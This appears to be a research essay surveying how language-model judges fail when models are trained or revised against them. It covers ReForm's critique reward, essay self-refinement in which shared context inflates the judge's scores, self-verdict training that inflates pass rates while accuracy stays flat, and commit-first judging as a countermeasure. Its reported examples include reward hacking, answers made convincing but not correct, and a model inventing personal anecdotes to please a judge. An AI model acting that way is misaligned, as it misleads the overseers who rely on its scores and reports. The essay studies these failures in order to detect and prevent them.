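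In one published run, the problem is to find the x that minimises x² − 14x + 3, and the answer is given as 7. ReForm's first draft states that the expression's value at 7 is at most its value at any other x. The critique rejects this for not identifying 7 as the minimiser, although the inequality does exactly that. The second draft adds that no other x achieves the minimum. The question arguably implies this, so the revision did no harm, but the critique's reason for it was poor.

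Chen and colleagues first trained ReForm to imitate about 447,000 examples that a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, had produced by drafting, checking and revising. 83% of the examples contained only one draft. They then trained ReForm with reinforcement learning on 2,048 problems.

This starting point encourages the model to approve its own drafts without checking them. If most first drafts are correct, it can label every one "correct" and rarely be wrong. Rewarding only the final translation does little to discourage this, because a careful check raises the reward only when the first draft is wrong and the model manages to repair it.

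ReForm's training uses two kinds of reward. The final translation receives a reward of 1 if it compiles and a judge, CriticLean-14B, classifies it as consistent with the problem. Each critique receives 1 if Qwen3-235B labels it accurate, and 0 if it misses a fault, invents one or approves a wrong draft.

The training method, Prospective Bounded Sequence Optimization, turns these rewards into a return for each round, where a round is a draft plus its critique. The return is the round's own reward plus a discounted share of what comes later:

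$$G_t = \mathrm{clip}(r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1},\ 0,\ 1)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the critique in round t, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The return for the final translation is its own reward. Training compares each return with the average across all the sequences the model wrote for that problem, and makes text that earned an above-average return more likely.

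Suppose that ReForm translates Goldbach's conjecture and that $\gamma$ is 0.5:

| Part of the sequence | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: the draft omits "greater than 2", and the critique points this out | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 |
| Round 2: the draft restores the condition but says "odd numbers" instead of "primes", and the critique approves it | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Final translation: the same as draft 2 | 0 | 0 |

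If only the final translation were rewarded, every part of this sequence would receive 0, the same as if the model had approved its first draft without checking it. The critique reward gives round 1 a score of 1, so the model learns to find faults even before it can reliably repair them.

The cap keeps the model from earning more by adding rounds. If draft 2 had been right, all three rewards would be 1. Without the cap, the returns would then be 1.75 for round 1, 1.5 for round 2 and 1 for the final translation.

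Oddly, a round's return covers its draft as well as its critique, so draft 1 shares in the full return of 1 even though it was wrong. Because only the final translation has to be right, ReForm gets as much credit for a wrong draft with an accurate complaint as for a right draft with an accurate approval.

### Did the critique reward help?

Chen and colleagues trained several versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of translations that compiled and that Qwen3-235B accepted.

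| Version | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.7 | 65.6 | 57.3 | 46.7 |
| No critique reward | 87.7 | 65.6 | 52.1 | 40.0 |
| No cap on returns | 84.0 | 59.6 | 48.9 | 26.7 |
| No reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 62.3 | 49.4 | 30.0 |
| One draft, no critique | 82.7 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 16.7 |

The critique reward made no difference on miniF2F or ProofNet. It added 5 points on PutnamBench, a set of 644 university competition problems, and 2 solved problems out of 30 on AIME 2025. The cap was more important, because without it reinforcement learning made the model worse on all four benchmarks.

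These scores are for final translations, so they don't show directly whether critiques become empty without the critique reward. One hint is that ReForm approved its first draft less often after reinforcement learning, 71% of the time compared with 86% before, although the critique reward may not be the whole reason.

### Who judged the judges?

To find out whether its judges were reliable, the ReForm team built ConsistencyCheck, a benchmark of 859 human-written Lean statements from miniF2F and ProofNet. Two experts compared each statement with its source, and a third settled disagreements. They found errors in 16.4% of the miniF2F statements and 38.5% of the ProofNet ones. One ProofNet statement has 11 where the source has √11, and "less than 80" where it has "at most 80". Some of the miniF2F errors are more debatable, because the experts also rejected statements that included an answer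 the question had not given. (ATF's test of near misses took some of its "right" statements from miniF2F, so its judges may have been correct to reject a few of them.)

The best judge on ConsistencyCheck, Gemini-2.5-Pro, agreed with the experts 85.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for Qwen3-235B and 79.1% for CriticLean-14B. These averages don't show how often a judge accepts a wrong statement, which is the error that matters most in training. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that Qwen3-235B accepted about a quarter of the wrong statements and CriticLean-14B about a third. A model could therefore raise its reward considerably by learning to make the mistakes its judge accepts.

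Chen and colleagues argue that ReForm's gains are too large to be noise in the judging. This is a good reply to the worry that the judge errs at random, but the gains could still come from reward hacking, which would make the judge's errors systematically favour ReForm.

Using different judges for training and evaluation is a better safeguard, but ReForm only partly separates them. CriticLean-14B rewarded the final translations and Qwen3-235B produced the main reported scores, but Qwen3-235B also wrote the starting examples and graded the critiques during training. The team also checked the results with CriticLean-14B, which they call independent even though ReForm was trained on its verdicts.

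Comparing the two judges is still informative, because if ReForm had learned to exploit CriticLean-14B, its lead over the best rival of similar size should be larger with that judge than with Qwen3-235B. The lead is larger for the 8-billion-parameter model, at 18.0 points against 14.8, but smaller for the 32-billion-parameter model, at 16.7 against 22.6.

The only check from outside the training is human. Experts graded the smaller model's final translations on two benchmarks:

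| Percentage accepted | Human experts | Qwen3-235B | CriticLean-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 86.1 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| ProofNet | 69.4 | 65.6 | 69.4 |

A model that had learned to exploit its judges' errors would get noticeably higher scores from them than from human experts. Qwen3-235B scored the translations 1.6 points higher than the experts did on miniF2F and 3.8 points lower on ProofNet. CriticLean-14B scored them 6 points higher on miniF2F and matched the experts on ProofNet. This is good evidence against large-scale hacking on these two benchmarks, but totals can agree even when verdicts on individual translations differ, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out.

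However, hacking was also least likely to show up on these benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised the judge's score by only 2.5 points on miniF2F and 3.3 on ProofNet, so the human check could barely have detected hacking even if the whole gain had been fake. The score rose by 8 points on PutnamBench and 17 on AIME 2025, but no humans checked those gains. ATF's results suggest treating them with caution, since its judges were roughly accurate on the easier benchmarks but far too lenient on CombiBench, the hardest. The experts also didn't grade ReForm's outputs from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the gap between judge and human changed.

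ConsistencyCheck can't fill this gap, because the people who wrote its statements weren't trying to satisfy a judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) notes that such tests measure what a judge accepts, not how often a model will produce each flaw. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model tries it and the judge rewards it. In other training runs, where models learned from their own verdicts, the judge's score diverged from accuracy, so ReForm's good result on two benchmarks may not hold for longer training or harder problems.

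## Essays rewritten to please a judge that shares their context

ATF and ReForm learned from their judges' verdicts on thousands of training problems. A model with fixed weights can also drift towards outputs its judge scores highly, within a single conversation. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, where a language model revised college application essays using feedback from a second copy of itself. With GPT-3.5, the second copy's scores rose, while human readers using the same rubric found that the essays stopped improving and then got worse.

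Wenda Xu and colleagues had found in the same year that models increasingly overrate their own revisions. But Xu's team measured true quality mostly by comparing the revisions with reference answers, and used a human annotator in only one experiment. Jane Pan and colleagues describe their study as the first to compare the judge's scores with human scores for the same quality the judge was grading.

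### Six versions of an essay

The experiment began with 23 personal essays collected in 2019, before applicants could easily have had a chatbot write them. The judge graded each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, added an overall grade, and wrote comments and suggestions. The author then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, including the original. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both judge and author with different instructions, and neither was told that the other was a language model.

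In one published GPT-3.5 run, the essay is about a student whose choral speaking team doesn't turn up for practice. The student wins the team over by having lunch with them, and concludes that a leader should inspire people, not force them. These are the judge's grades (the transcripts list originality separately):

| Version | What the author changed | Style | Depth | Detail | Originality | Grammar |
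|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | Rephrased most sentences | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | Added a closing passage on leadership | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | Nothing | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | Cut a joke, added more on leadership | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | Added still more on leadership | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The judge's feedback repeatedly called for deeper reflection, and the author added sentences that sounded reflective. By the last version, the missed practice had become the foundation of a "leadership philosophy" that affects every part of the student's life. The original ended with an offhand joke about the team's success in the competition. The author cut it in version 4, and the style grade went up.

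Version 3 is identical to version 2, but the judge took off one point for depth and two for detail. Score changes within a single run are therefore partly noise. The evidence for reward hacking comes from averages over many runs.

### The same judge without the history

The human graders were 23 freelancers with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each essay, and none saw two versions of the same essay. They therefore couldn't reward an essay for improving or for incorporating advice, whereas the judge in the loop could, because its context contained earlier drafts and its own comments on them.

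To see how much this mattered, Pan and colleagues added an outside judge. It used the same model and rubric, but received only one essay at a time and did not influence the revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the inside judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores, but the inside judge scored the revised essays much higher than the humans did. Its scores levelled off near the end, while the human scores fell. The outside judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout.

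The inflation depended on the judge having the conversation in its context, which makes this failure slightly different from what people usually mean by reward hacking. If the author had found a style of writing that GPT-3.5 overrates, the outside judge should have overrated it too, since it was also GPT-3.5. A developer can remove the inflation from the final score by grading the essay again in a fresh context. Regrading doesn't repair the essay, however, because the inside judge's advice had already influenced all five revisions. Regrading is also less of a safeguard after weight training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that such training can produce outputs that fool the judge outright.

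### How much history, and whose

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. With 23 essays in each of four settings, this made 92 runs per model. The GPT-3.5 results were:

| | Judge sees 1 earlier round | Judge sees 3 earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Author sees 1 | Clear gap between judge and humans | No significant gap |
| Author sees 3 | No significant gap | Largest gap |

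In both settings with clear gaps, the author and judge saw the same history. The amount of history can't explain this pattern, because a judge that saw three rounds while the author saw one had more history than the judge in the top-left setting, yet it didn't significantly overrate the essays.

I find this result hard to interpret. If the judge gave higher scores because it saw that the author had taken its advice, it should have done so whenever it saw three rounds, regardless of what the author saw. With 23 essays per setting, a real gap could also fail to reach significance. I think the comparison between the inside and outside judges is the firmer result.

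Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge, being the same model, rely on the same shortcuts in judging an essay, so the revisions move towards text that both wrongly consider good. They did not test this hypothesis by pairing an author with a different model as judge. In its simplest form, it also conflicts with the outside judge's scores, because that judge was a fresh copy of the same model and should have had the same blind spots. The scores fit better with the idea that the two roles develop a shared misreading of the rubric during the conversation, which a fresh copy doesn't have.

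### Grammar and everything else

For grammar and punctuation, GPT-3.5's scores and the human scores rose together over the rounds. For the other criteria, the human scores either stopped rising after the first revision or fell in the last few. The overall score therefore combined one criterion on which revision kept helping with several on which it soon stopped helping.

One reason may be that language models were poor judges of prose to begin with. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, collected 4,729 human judgments of which of two texts was better written. Most of the general-purpose models they tested, including GPT-4o and o1, did little better than guessing. A smaller model trained on professional writers' edits got 74% right. When it chose among several revisions of a draft, experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66% of the time. A loop could therefore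 employ a judge that is better at assessing prose than the model doing the writing, though that judge would still often choose wrongly.

GPT-4 showed a weaker effect than GPT-3.5 in the essay experiment. It still scored its revisions higher than humans did, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

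### When the score is right but leaves something out

Another 2024 study, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* by Alexander Pan and colleagues, is easy to confuse with this one. As Jane Pan and colleagues describe it, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. Simulated people replaced human readers.

The score in the tweet experiment may have been accurate. The tweets may have become more engaging while also becoming more toxic, which the score didn't measure. A toxicity penalty would be a natural remedy. In the essay experiment, the judge was wrong about the quality it was grading, so giving the same judge more criteria wouldn't obviously help.

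Both problems can occur in one loop. In a published GPT-4 run, the original essay is a list of advice on how to be happy, and the judge's feedback is to add personal examples. The author invents a lonely semester "during my college years", although the essay is supposed to be by a college applicant, and the depth grade rises from 7 to 9. After feedback to add more, the author invents a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer, and the next feedback praises this as a real-world example. The rubric has no criterion for truth, and the human graders had no original to compare with, so they couldn't have penalised the inventions either.

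### Does it still happen?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but more recent studies have each tested part of the essay experiment. Together they suggest that revising for a judge can improve a text, that the judge's score is still a poor measure of the improvement, and that a judge's history still affects its grades. They don't settle whether human scores still fall in later rounds.

The closest current test, *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-5.6 draft patent applications and revise them for four rounds. A separate judge graded each draft from 1 to 10 on five qualities, without seeing earlier drafts. In the low-effort setting, the average grade rose from 5.43 to 6.71 when the agent received the judge's report, and to 6.33 when it was only told to improve the draft. The gain without feedback was about 70% of the gain with it. At higher effort, it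 was about half.

A patent attorney also graded 22 of the study's drafts:

| Quality | Correlation between judge and attorney | Judge's average minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.6 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.62 | +3.4 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | +1.6 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.1 |
| Resilience in examination | 0.04 | +1.6 |

The judge's overall grades had a correlation of 0.72 with the attorney's, but the judge had almost no ability to tell which drafts had stronger claims in the attorney's view. This is a serious weakness because a patent's claims define what it protects. An agent could raise its overall grade by improving the figures and adding technical detail without improving the claims. The correlations also pool the drafts, so they don't show whether the attorney's grades rose from round to round, and a second attorney might have disagreed with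 the first.

*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites machine-learning papers to raise the score a language model gives them, on a rubric chosen because it predicts citations. The system runs for up to 120 rounds and keeps the best-scoring version. It may change a paper's presentation but not its results. People with research or engineering experience in the field compared 364 originals with their revisions, without knowing which was which. Three people read each pair, and the majority preferred the revision in 287 cases, or 79%.

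This is strong evidence that optimising a judge's score can produce text that people prefer to the original. It doesn't rule out the essay pattern, because people compared only the first and last versions. If most of the improvement came early, the final version would still have won even if the later rounds added nothing or did some harm. The readers also judged overall quality, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have introduced subtle inaccuracies.

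The gap between human and machine grades isn't inevitable, either. In *LLM Review* (2026), agents revised short stories after blind feedback from other agents. The judge's average grades were within 0.02 points of the human averages on a 5-point scale.

Other studies show that scores rise easily when nobody checks them against human opinion. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrote 60 conference papers in a single pass. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed the results, and more scores rose than fell with each reviewer. So a score can rise even when the rewriter and reviewer don't share a conversation or a model. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) used Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor for ten rounds, and the score rose for 36% of 984 papers. No human graded the edited papers, so the gains could come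 from real improvements in clarity, flattery of the reviewer, or both.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that one round of revision using a judge's feedback raised the grades given by an independent model in all eight settings tested, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. On questions with definite answers, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) finds that repeated self-revision stops helping after the first pass. The human scores for most essay criteria also stopped rising after one revision, so a short loop seems a sensible default. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) finds that vague requests for improvement often stop helping or do harm after a few turns, while specific ones remain effective.

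### What history does to newer judges

The finding that a judge grades differently when it sees the conversation has held up well, but the grades don't always rise. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade the same 20 texts with and without a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a low score, which the researchers had picked at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell by 0.7 points on a 5-point scale, and the share above the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. In a test on one text, telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the old score didn't reduce the effect.

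A judge that sees its own earlier grades should therefore tend to stay near them. In the essay loop, the early grades were the lowest, so this tendency would have held the later ones down. Something else must have pushed them up.

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, made a comparison similar to the one between inside and outside judges. An agent answered a question, read simulated opinions from other people and answered again. Judges then graded the final answer with and without seeing those opinions. When all the opinions were wrong, Mistral-7B graded the same answer lower if it could see them, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini graded it higher. A developer therefore can't correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount from every judge's score.

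Seeing its own earlier review may hurt a judge's accuracy more than seeing how the work was produced. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, documents and scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them, scoring the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%. A single review in the session that had produced the work scored 27.1%, which isn't significantly different. A second review in that session, with the first still visible, scored 21.7%. I would treat this as suggestive, because the record-keeping was weak and Song discarded one run whose findings might not have been genuine model output.

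*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) also bears on the hypothesis of shared mistakes. It compares judges of mathematics and coding answers written by the small model Qwen3.5-4B. On a coding benchmark, replacing the model's own judgment with that of the more capable GPT-OSS-20B raised the share of problems where the top-ranked answer was correct from 57% to 72%. But a larger model from Qwen's own family also did better than the self-judge, and Gemma-4-E4B, a different model with similar overall bias, was only slightly better. Gemma was right and the self-judge wrong on 7.7% of answer pairs, while the reverse was true on 6.2%. Different models do make different mistakes, but here the judge's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was grading its own work.

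### From essays to theorems

A translation agent has less room to drift than an essay writer, because a translation is finished once it states the same claim as the source, while an essay can always be deeper or more vivid. The translation judge also sees the source, so it can catch an invented hypothesis, whereas the essay judge could not tell that Lisa was invented.

The split between grammar and the other criteria has a parallel in translation. In the loop by Lan Zhang and colleagues, the judge's scores for formal quality, which is partly a matter of taste, inflated much more than its scores for meaning. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested four kinds of text and also found that an old score affected code the least. Grades for code review fell by 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for creative writing, factual answers and summaries. They tested only five texts of each kind, so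 this difference is only suggestive.

But a definite meaning helps only if the judge can recognise it. When Guerra and colleagues gave judges answers known to be correct, the judges rated 97.5% of them highly with a reference answer but only 73% without one. Translation judges usually have no reference. Revising the wording can also change the meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models editing people's essays about self-driving cars often made the writer's conclusion more neutral or more favourable to the cars. The swap of "every" for "some" in the earlier theorem about primes also changed the meaning.

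On tasks with right answers, a model reviewing its own work may also err by being too harsh. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review rejected 35% of the correct answers and produced no significant gain in accuracy. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. The harm was small mainly because the model that wrote the answers left 15 of 18 wrongly rejected ones unchanged. The 3 it changed all became wrong. A translation agent that has to satisfy its judge before it can stop can't limit the harm by leaving rejected work unchanged.

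The essay results apply most directly to systems where the translator and judge share a context. ATF's judges see only the problem and the code, so they resemble the outside judge. ReForm critiques its drafts with the whole history in its context, though its critique reward may have trained it not to be swayed by that history. A simple test would be to show ReForm its own final translations in a fresh context and count how many it still approves.

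## Models trained on their own verdicts

Grading in a fresh context removed most of the inflation in the essay experiment, but it is a weaker safeguard once a model trains on its own verdicts, because the habits that inflate the judge's scores become part of the weights. In Chenyu Zhou's controlled study of this kind of training, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), models answered school mathematics problems and judged their own answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20.

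### School mathematics without the working

The problems came from GSM8K, a standard set whose answers are single numbers. In the main runs, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, was both student and judge. A round of training had three steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. As judge, it read the problem, the answer and a short explanation attached to the answer, and gave a score from 0 to 1. It never saw the correct answer. A score of 0.5 or more was a pass.
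3. Where a problem had both a passing and a failing answer, Zhou paired them and trained the model to prefer the one that passed.

A program measured true accuracy by comparing the model's final numbers with the official answers to 1,319 other problems. Those answers never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward, so the check was held out. Because a number either matches or doesn't, the check also left little room for the disputes that arise in human audits of Lean translations.

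Qwen3-4B normally solves about 93% of these problems, which would leave the judge few wrong answers to accept. Zhou therefore switched off the model's reasoning and asked only for a final answer followed by a "trace". Accuracy fell to about 21%. The model probably had to pick a number first and then write an explanation that made it sound right.

Unlike the essays' quality, accuracy didn't fall during training, but it had little chance to rise either. Zhou based the reward on the official answers in a control run, and even that didn't make the model more capable. We therefore can't infer from the flat accuracy how much a better reward would have achieved. The control does show that the inflation came from the judge's verdicts, not the training method.

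Inflation was common but did not occur in every run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and hardly moved in the other two. The answers also got longer in the three inflated runs.

### Why the gap has a ceiling

A short calculation shows how far a pass rate can exceed accuracy. As before, let e be the share of answers that are wrong, m the judge's false acceptance rate and f its false rejection rate. The judge passes a fraction 1 − f of the correct answers and a fraction m of the wrong ones:

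$$\text{pass rate} = (1-e)(1-f) + em$$

Accuracy is 1 − e. Subtracting it leaves

$$\text{gap} = em - (1-e)f$$

The first term counts the wrong answers the judge accepted, and the second counts the correct answers it rejected. Since m can't exceed 1 and f can't be negative, the gap can't exceed e, the share of wrong answers.

With accuracy at 0.20, the gap can be at most 0.80. In the main runs it grew from 0.52 to 0.74, close to this maximum. Zhou also reports that the trained model's correct answers passed only 6 points more often than its wrong ones. Given the overall pass rate of 0.94, the judge accepted about 93% of wrong answers and 99% of correct ones.

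The ceiling explains why accurate models showed little inflation. If a model is right 93% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer overstates the model's accuracy by only 7 points, so a small gap is weak evidence that the judge is reliable. The judge's two kinds of error can also cancel out. If a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the share of answers it accepts will exactly match the model's accuracy.

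Zhou ran the same training on four sizes of Qwen3, measured on a slightly easier subset of 128 problems:

| Model size | Accuracy after training | Pass rate | Gap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 4B | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 8B | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 14B | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The largest model has the smallest gap, but mainly because its ceiling is lower. The 8B model came closest to its ceiling.

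Judges can have a high false acceptance rate even before a model is trained against them. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested two of the same models on calculations about perovskite solar cells, where about 20% of the answers were correct. Without an answer key, Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-14B accepted 46%. With the key in the prompt, they accepted 17% and 10%.

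### Larger judges, other judges and panels

Most developers would respond to Zhou's result by using a better judge or several judges, but in Zhou's tests both approaches still accepted most of the trained Qwen3-4B's wrong answers. A 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted 77% of them. The original judge accepted 72% even when told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55% in one run and 65% on average over three.

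The panel's strictest member accepted 57% in the run where the panel accepted 55%, so giving two more judges a veto lowered the acceptance rate by only 2 percentage points. If the three judges had made their errors independently, the panel would have accepted 47%. Correlated errors are only part of the problem, because a panel that accepted 47% would also be useless.

The rest comes from optimisation. Three independent judges that each accept 60% of wrong answers will unanimously accept only 22% of them. But if training makes wrong answers so plausible that each judge accepts 95% of them, the panel accepts 86%. Zhou proves more generally that if every judge's chance of accepting an answer approaches 1 as the answer becomes more plausible, so does the panel's, whether it requires a majority or a unanimous vote.

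The model was trained only against its own verdicts, but it learned to write wrong answers that the other judges accepted too. After training, all three judges accepted a wrong answer in 255 cases where they had not all accepted the answer from before training. In 117 of those cases, none of them had accepted the earlier answer.

Using other judges during training didn't solve the problem either. When a Llama judge supplied the reward for a Qwen model, the final gap was smaller but still large, at 0.40. When the whole panel supplied the reward, the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

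Outside judges do better in studies where the outputs weren't optimised against them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that judges from other families are often more useful than self-judging. Zhou's panel did better on ordinary code that nobody had optimised, accepting 16% of wrong programs, compared with 26% for its best member. ATF's two judges together passed only 5.8% of slightly altered translations, but those alterations didn't come from training against the judges.

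### The judge answers first

Zhou had the judge write "My answer:" and a number before comparing anything, and accepted the student's answer only if it matched that number. The judge could see the student's answer throughout. The false acceptance rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012, which amounts to about one accepted wrong answer in the test of 128 problems.

Zhou calls this the commit-first rule. Suppose the correct answer is 72 and the student wrote 68. A commit-first judge accepts only if its own answer is also 68, however persuasive the student's explanation is. It can therefore accept a wrong answer only when it has reached the same wrong answer itself. If its answer doesn't depend on the student's, its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. For Qwen3-4B, that limit is about 7%.

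*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models judges without an answer key as if they all silently solved the problem and compared their answer with the student's. If they did, the 7% limit would apply to ordinary judging too. But Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers even when told to solve the problem itself, so the student's answer evidently influenced it.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 models on 21 tasks and found that a model's ability to do a task was only weakly correlated with its ability to judge answers to it. Giving the judge its own answer as a reference made the correlation much stronger.

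Completely hiding the student's answer worked about equally well. Across all 1,319 problems, the judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. Zhou also used this blind version as the training reward. In three runs, it passed none of about 380 wrong answers, so the pass rate didn't inflate. Accuracy stayed flat, as it had in the control run.

Zhou credits the improvement to the judge committing to its own answer before using the student's. That is plausible, but the acceptance rule changed too. The ordinary judge could calculate 72 and still give a student's answer of 68 a good score, whereas the commit-first judge couldn't. In the Gemma experiments, the blind solver also had its reasoning switched on and could write 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so some of its advantage there may come from thinking for longer.

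A larger limitation is that the judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, and was useful here only because Zhou had stopped the student from reasoning. When a model works at the edge of its ability, the judge may not be able to solve the problems either.

### Picking the best of 16

Zhou also reproduced the inflation without any training and with reasoning enabled, which addresses part of this worry. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the share of programs the judge passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

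Programs that do the same thing can look very different, so exact matching would not work. Instead, the judge committed to a sketch of an algorithm before scoring. This reduced the best-of-16 gap for an 8B-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23, a much smaller improvement than on school mathematics. For the 1.7B judge, it raised the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 because most of that model's own solutions were wrong. Requiring a complete program instead of a sketch gave similar results.

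The prompt's wording had an even larger effect on some judges. Llama-3.1-8B underrated its chosen programs by 11 points with a strict prompt and overrated them by 72 points with a lenient one, although it judged the same 1,920 programs with both.

Zhou found the same pattern on 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Ministral-3-8B judged 16 of its own answers to each problem, and the gap for its chosen answers was 35 points. This evidence is weaker because nearly a third of the outputs had no readable final answer.

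### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with stronger models and found a case where it backfired. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python functions over 12 rounds of eight, and the two best from each round seeded the next. Half of the score came from tests the search could see and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured whether the functions really worked. (Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the run records and tests.)

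One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. A correct function joins (1, 2) and (2, 3) but leaves (1, 2) and (3, 4) separate. With an ordinary judge, 90 of 96 functions in one run and 93 in another scored at least 0.8 while failing the hidden tests. The winning function merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), and Opus cited the line that caused this error as a reason for full marks. With commit-first judging, none of the 96 functions in either run scored at least 0.8 while failing the tests.

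On a duration-parsing task, commit-first judging raised the number of such functions from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Opus's solution accepted malformed input, so functions with the same fault matched it. In one run, the functions got exactly the same score on the hidden tests as Opus's solution, while the search's score was 0.99.

Gozel suggests checking in advance whether the judge can do the task, which cost pennies here. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and never solved the duration task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times, and only 4 of 96 functions fooled it as an ordinary judge, so the more capable model was the worse judge for that task. Opus may also have been lucky to commit to a correct solution, though three attempts are too few to tell. Only two of Gozel's four tasks showed any gap, and a larger study could find a different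 balance between help and harm.

Few developers use the method. Gozel examined 24 standard judge configurations from eight popular evaluation packages, and none requires the judge to commit to an answer before seeing the candidate's. Nine include a prompt to solve the problem step by step with the candidate's answer visible. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers under a similar instruction.

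### What a translation judge could commit to

Unlike Zhou's arithmetic judge, a translation judge can detect some errors, such as a missing "greater than 2", without translating the statement. For this reason, *Competence, Not Accuracy* excludes tasks with cheap local checks or an external standard from its model. But translation judges do accept wrong statements, so it's worth asking what committing first would mean for them.

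In the most direct version, the judge writes its own Lean statement before seeing the agent's, and a program compares the two. Comparing the text would reject most correct translations, since they can differ in variable names, the order of hypotheses and the choice of Mathlib definitions. Checking in Lean whether each statement implies the other is too lenient. "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" would pass, because Lean can prove both outright using Mathlib. With a stronger prover, more pairs of unrelated statements would pass.

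*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test between these extremes. Two statements count as equivalent only if each can be turned into the other through certain small steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting a term with one of Mathlib's equations. A program checks that the proof uses only such steps. On a benchmark of labelled pairs, an automatic search for these proofs found 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and accepted no non-equivalent ones. When a language model wrote the proofs and the program checked them, this method recognised 81% of another set of 407 equivalent pairs and accepted none of 104 non-equivalent ones.

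Those figures assume a trusted reference translation, but a commit-first judge would have only its own. If it translated 80% of sentences correctly and the test recognised 81% of equivalent pairs, it would confirm only about 65% of the agent's correct translations. An agent that had to revise every mismatch would needlessly rewrite the other 35%. A more sensible loop would accept matches and let an ordinary judge or a person settle mismatches.

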